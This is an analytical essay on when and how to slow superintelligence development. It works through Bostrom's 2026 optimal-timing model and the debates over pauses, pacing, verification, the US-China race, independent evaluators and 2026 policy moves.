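Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, objects to comparing its development with Russian roulette. In a 2026 paper, he compares it instead with risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Refusing the surgery isn't safe either, because the disease, which represents the roughly 170,000 deaths that now occur every day, continues.

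The paper begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. The average living person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failure would kill everyone at once. If $P$ is the probability of failure, building it raises life expectancy when

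$$(1-P) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any $P$ below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Write $p_0$ for the initial risk, $r$ for the rate at which research reduces it, $m_0$ for the yearly death rate now (1/40) and $m_1$ for the rate after success (1/1400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

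$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, $r$ is 0.105. The table gives the results for several cases.

| Initial risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
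| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress often makes waiting pointless, and fast progress soon finishes the job, so the longest waits come in between. But the model also accepts very large risks. It recommends building superintelligence as soon as the risk falls to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

which is 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. In the bottom left case, people wait 14 years and then go ahead with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

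Bostrom then considers factors that would change how long to wait. The wait gets longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. A much better quality of life after success would shorten it, as would giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would lengthen the wait considerably. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is, although it could affect the wait more than most of the factors the paper does model.

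Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the weeks and months after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone fully deploys it, because researchers can then test the actual system. In many versions of his model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Amodei agrees that researchers learn more from powerful models, but he thinks today's models are already an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, some of the benefit Bostrom expects from a late pause is available now. Bostrom's plan also depends on someone being able to stop at the last moment, when competition would presumably be fiercest.

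### Counting the living and the unborn

The death rate in Bostrom's model seems too high for deciding how long to wait. He turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. But most living people are fairly young, and only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime.

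Suppose, for illustration, that only people now living count and that AI would end nearly all deaths. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of people alive today, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 20%, a year of research has to bring it down to 19.25%, which doesn't sound difficult. If the risk is 2%, the research has to bring it down to 1.25%, a cut of more than a third.

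If future people count as much as the living, and extinction would prevent 100 future lives for every person alive today, then extinction becomes 101 times as bad, while the deaths during the delay stay the same. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points, or one chance in 13,500. With more future people, the required cut is even smaller.

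Waiting also carries a risk on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. If the yearly risk from pandemics, nuclear war and the like is 0.1%, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these two risks against each other and found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety methods might therefore lead these actors to deploy AGI sooner, while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

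The forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he had planned to analyse future generations as well, but left them out because the text was already too long. When a commenter questioned the paper's focus on existing people, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that this was not the view he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

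Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is understandable, since "even a 97% risk is acceptable" is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it. But restricting the analysis to living people is reasonable, because many voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and a case for delay that relies entirely on those people is unlikely to persuade everyone. With the corrected death rate, the interests of living people alone appear to be enough to justify waiting several years if the risk is around 20% and research is steadily reducing it.

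### How a pause could backfire

All these calculations assume that someone can choose the date. In a section called "Theory of second best", Bostrom considers the real situation and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into secret military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it.

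He thinks these dangers depend on the kind of pause. When a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends once a rival catches up, so there is little risk of it becoming permanent. A national moratorium can last longer but makes militarisation more likely. A global ban with good verification would avoid some of the militarisation risk, but it is the most likely to become permanent, since no country could continue the work.

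Bostrom attaches no probabilities to this list, and someone could write an equally long one for continued racing. He does mention that even a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. His fear that later warnings will lose credibility if a call for a pause is ignored and no catastrophe follows also looks weaker after 2026. The 2023 letter roughly met those conditions, yet three years later leaders of the companies that had ignored it were calling for a slowdown themselves.

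Pacing avoids some of these harms because society keeps learning from new models and less delayed progress arrives at once when the restrictions end. But pacing is more likely than a pause to lead to another problem Bostrom worries about, which is rules that produce paperwork without reducing the danger.

### What outsiders could verify

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and distinguishes three versions. Input limits restrict the resources used to develop AI, such as computing power. Safety gates require a model to meet a standard before development continues. Speed limits cap how much progress can occur in a given time. Leicht wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence.

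Input limits are the simplest to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could easily get around them. For example, if a rule limited computing for research but not for serving customers, a company could generate training data on the computers it uses to serve customers. Safety gates address the danger more directly, but they require someone who can tell whether a model is safe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to hold back and the ability to evaluate risk as separate requirements for developing AI safely, and a gate needs both. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report show how hard the evaluation can be.

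A complete halt is in some ways easier to check than a slowdown. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were nearly level in AI development, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle. During a slowdown, data centres would still be running, and inspectors would have to determine whether the computers were improving a model or testing its safety. That requires people inside the company who can see what the computers are doing, and Leicht doubts that even they could follow events if AI systems were rapidly building their successors.

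The treaty's ban on research into algorithms would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but a few people could do some of this research on ordinary computers. A treaty limited to large training runs would be easier to enforce, but better algorithms would gradually make smaller runs dangerous.

### China's place in the argument

Opponents of an American slowdown usually argue that China would overtake the United States. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Two 90-day waits would erase a six-month lead if each delayed these companies by the full 90 days. The lead is shorter for models the public can use. Raschka found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best closed models in December.

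Waiting would not set progress back much, because other work would continue in the meantime. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to preserve its lead, and Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But the United States may find it difficult to ask China for a joint slowdown while trying to hold back Chinese industry. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is another way to keep them behind.

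In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. These steps are far from a limit on training, which would require each side to let the other inspect its most valuable facilities, but they are evidence against the claim that the two countries can't cooperate on AI safety at all.

Leicht thinks the "but China" objection is already losing force in Washington, because the American lead is large enough and progress alarming enough that politicians might act without a deal. This argument applies to a slowdown of weeks or months. A long halt by the United States alone would still give China the lead, so the treaty, unlike modest pacing, needs Chinese participation.

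### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think an AI company should design its own restraints. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead in November.

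The second essay answers part of this criticism by proposing a law that would require evaluators and let outside testers block a model. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report also suggests that an evaluator can work closely with a company and still criticise it. But Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and neither the law nor the review removes the temptation of a much better-paid job in the industry. A public agency that paid the evaluators and limited their moves into the industry would deal with this better, though it would have to compete for the same few experts.

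Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Thompson (2026) argues more mildly in *Frontier Overhangs* that support for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also give the leading companies a strategic advantage. A slowdown could protect a company that is ahead, and established firms can afford audits more easily than newcomers.

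The plan fits this accusation only partly. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt. It would require more than Anthropic does now, including a wait at least four times as long. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal rule that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both the override and the protection, and agrees with him. Even if the motive were entirely selfish, critics would have to show that the rules are worse than what would happen without them. Sacks's accusation is a good reason for legislators to write the law themselves and to take advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

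### Did "politically impossible" hold?

Until September 2026, a common argument against any slowdown was that rival companies would never agree to one. Then, according to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's call within hours, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not.

Their support had some value but committed them to very little. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An executive could therefore endorse a slowdown and safely expect none to follow. Delaying a model or giving outsiders access would have been better evidence.

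The government did not provide that help and, by Parekh's account, at first called the idea a hoax. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei notes that the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. His November proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

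The claim that rivals would never support pacing was wrong, but the claim that the government would not require it was still correct in early December. The second claim may also prove wrong. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

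The treaty is much further from adoption, because it needs several governments to accept intrusive inspections and give up a technology they consider vital. But its supporters can fairly reply that in 2023 a slowdown endorsed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also have seemed out of reach. A serious accident could quickly change opinion again. Leicht expects that if politicians become alarmed before anyone has worked out a better method, they will use a crude one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories or simply announcing a ban on recursive self-improvement.
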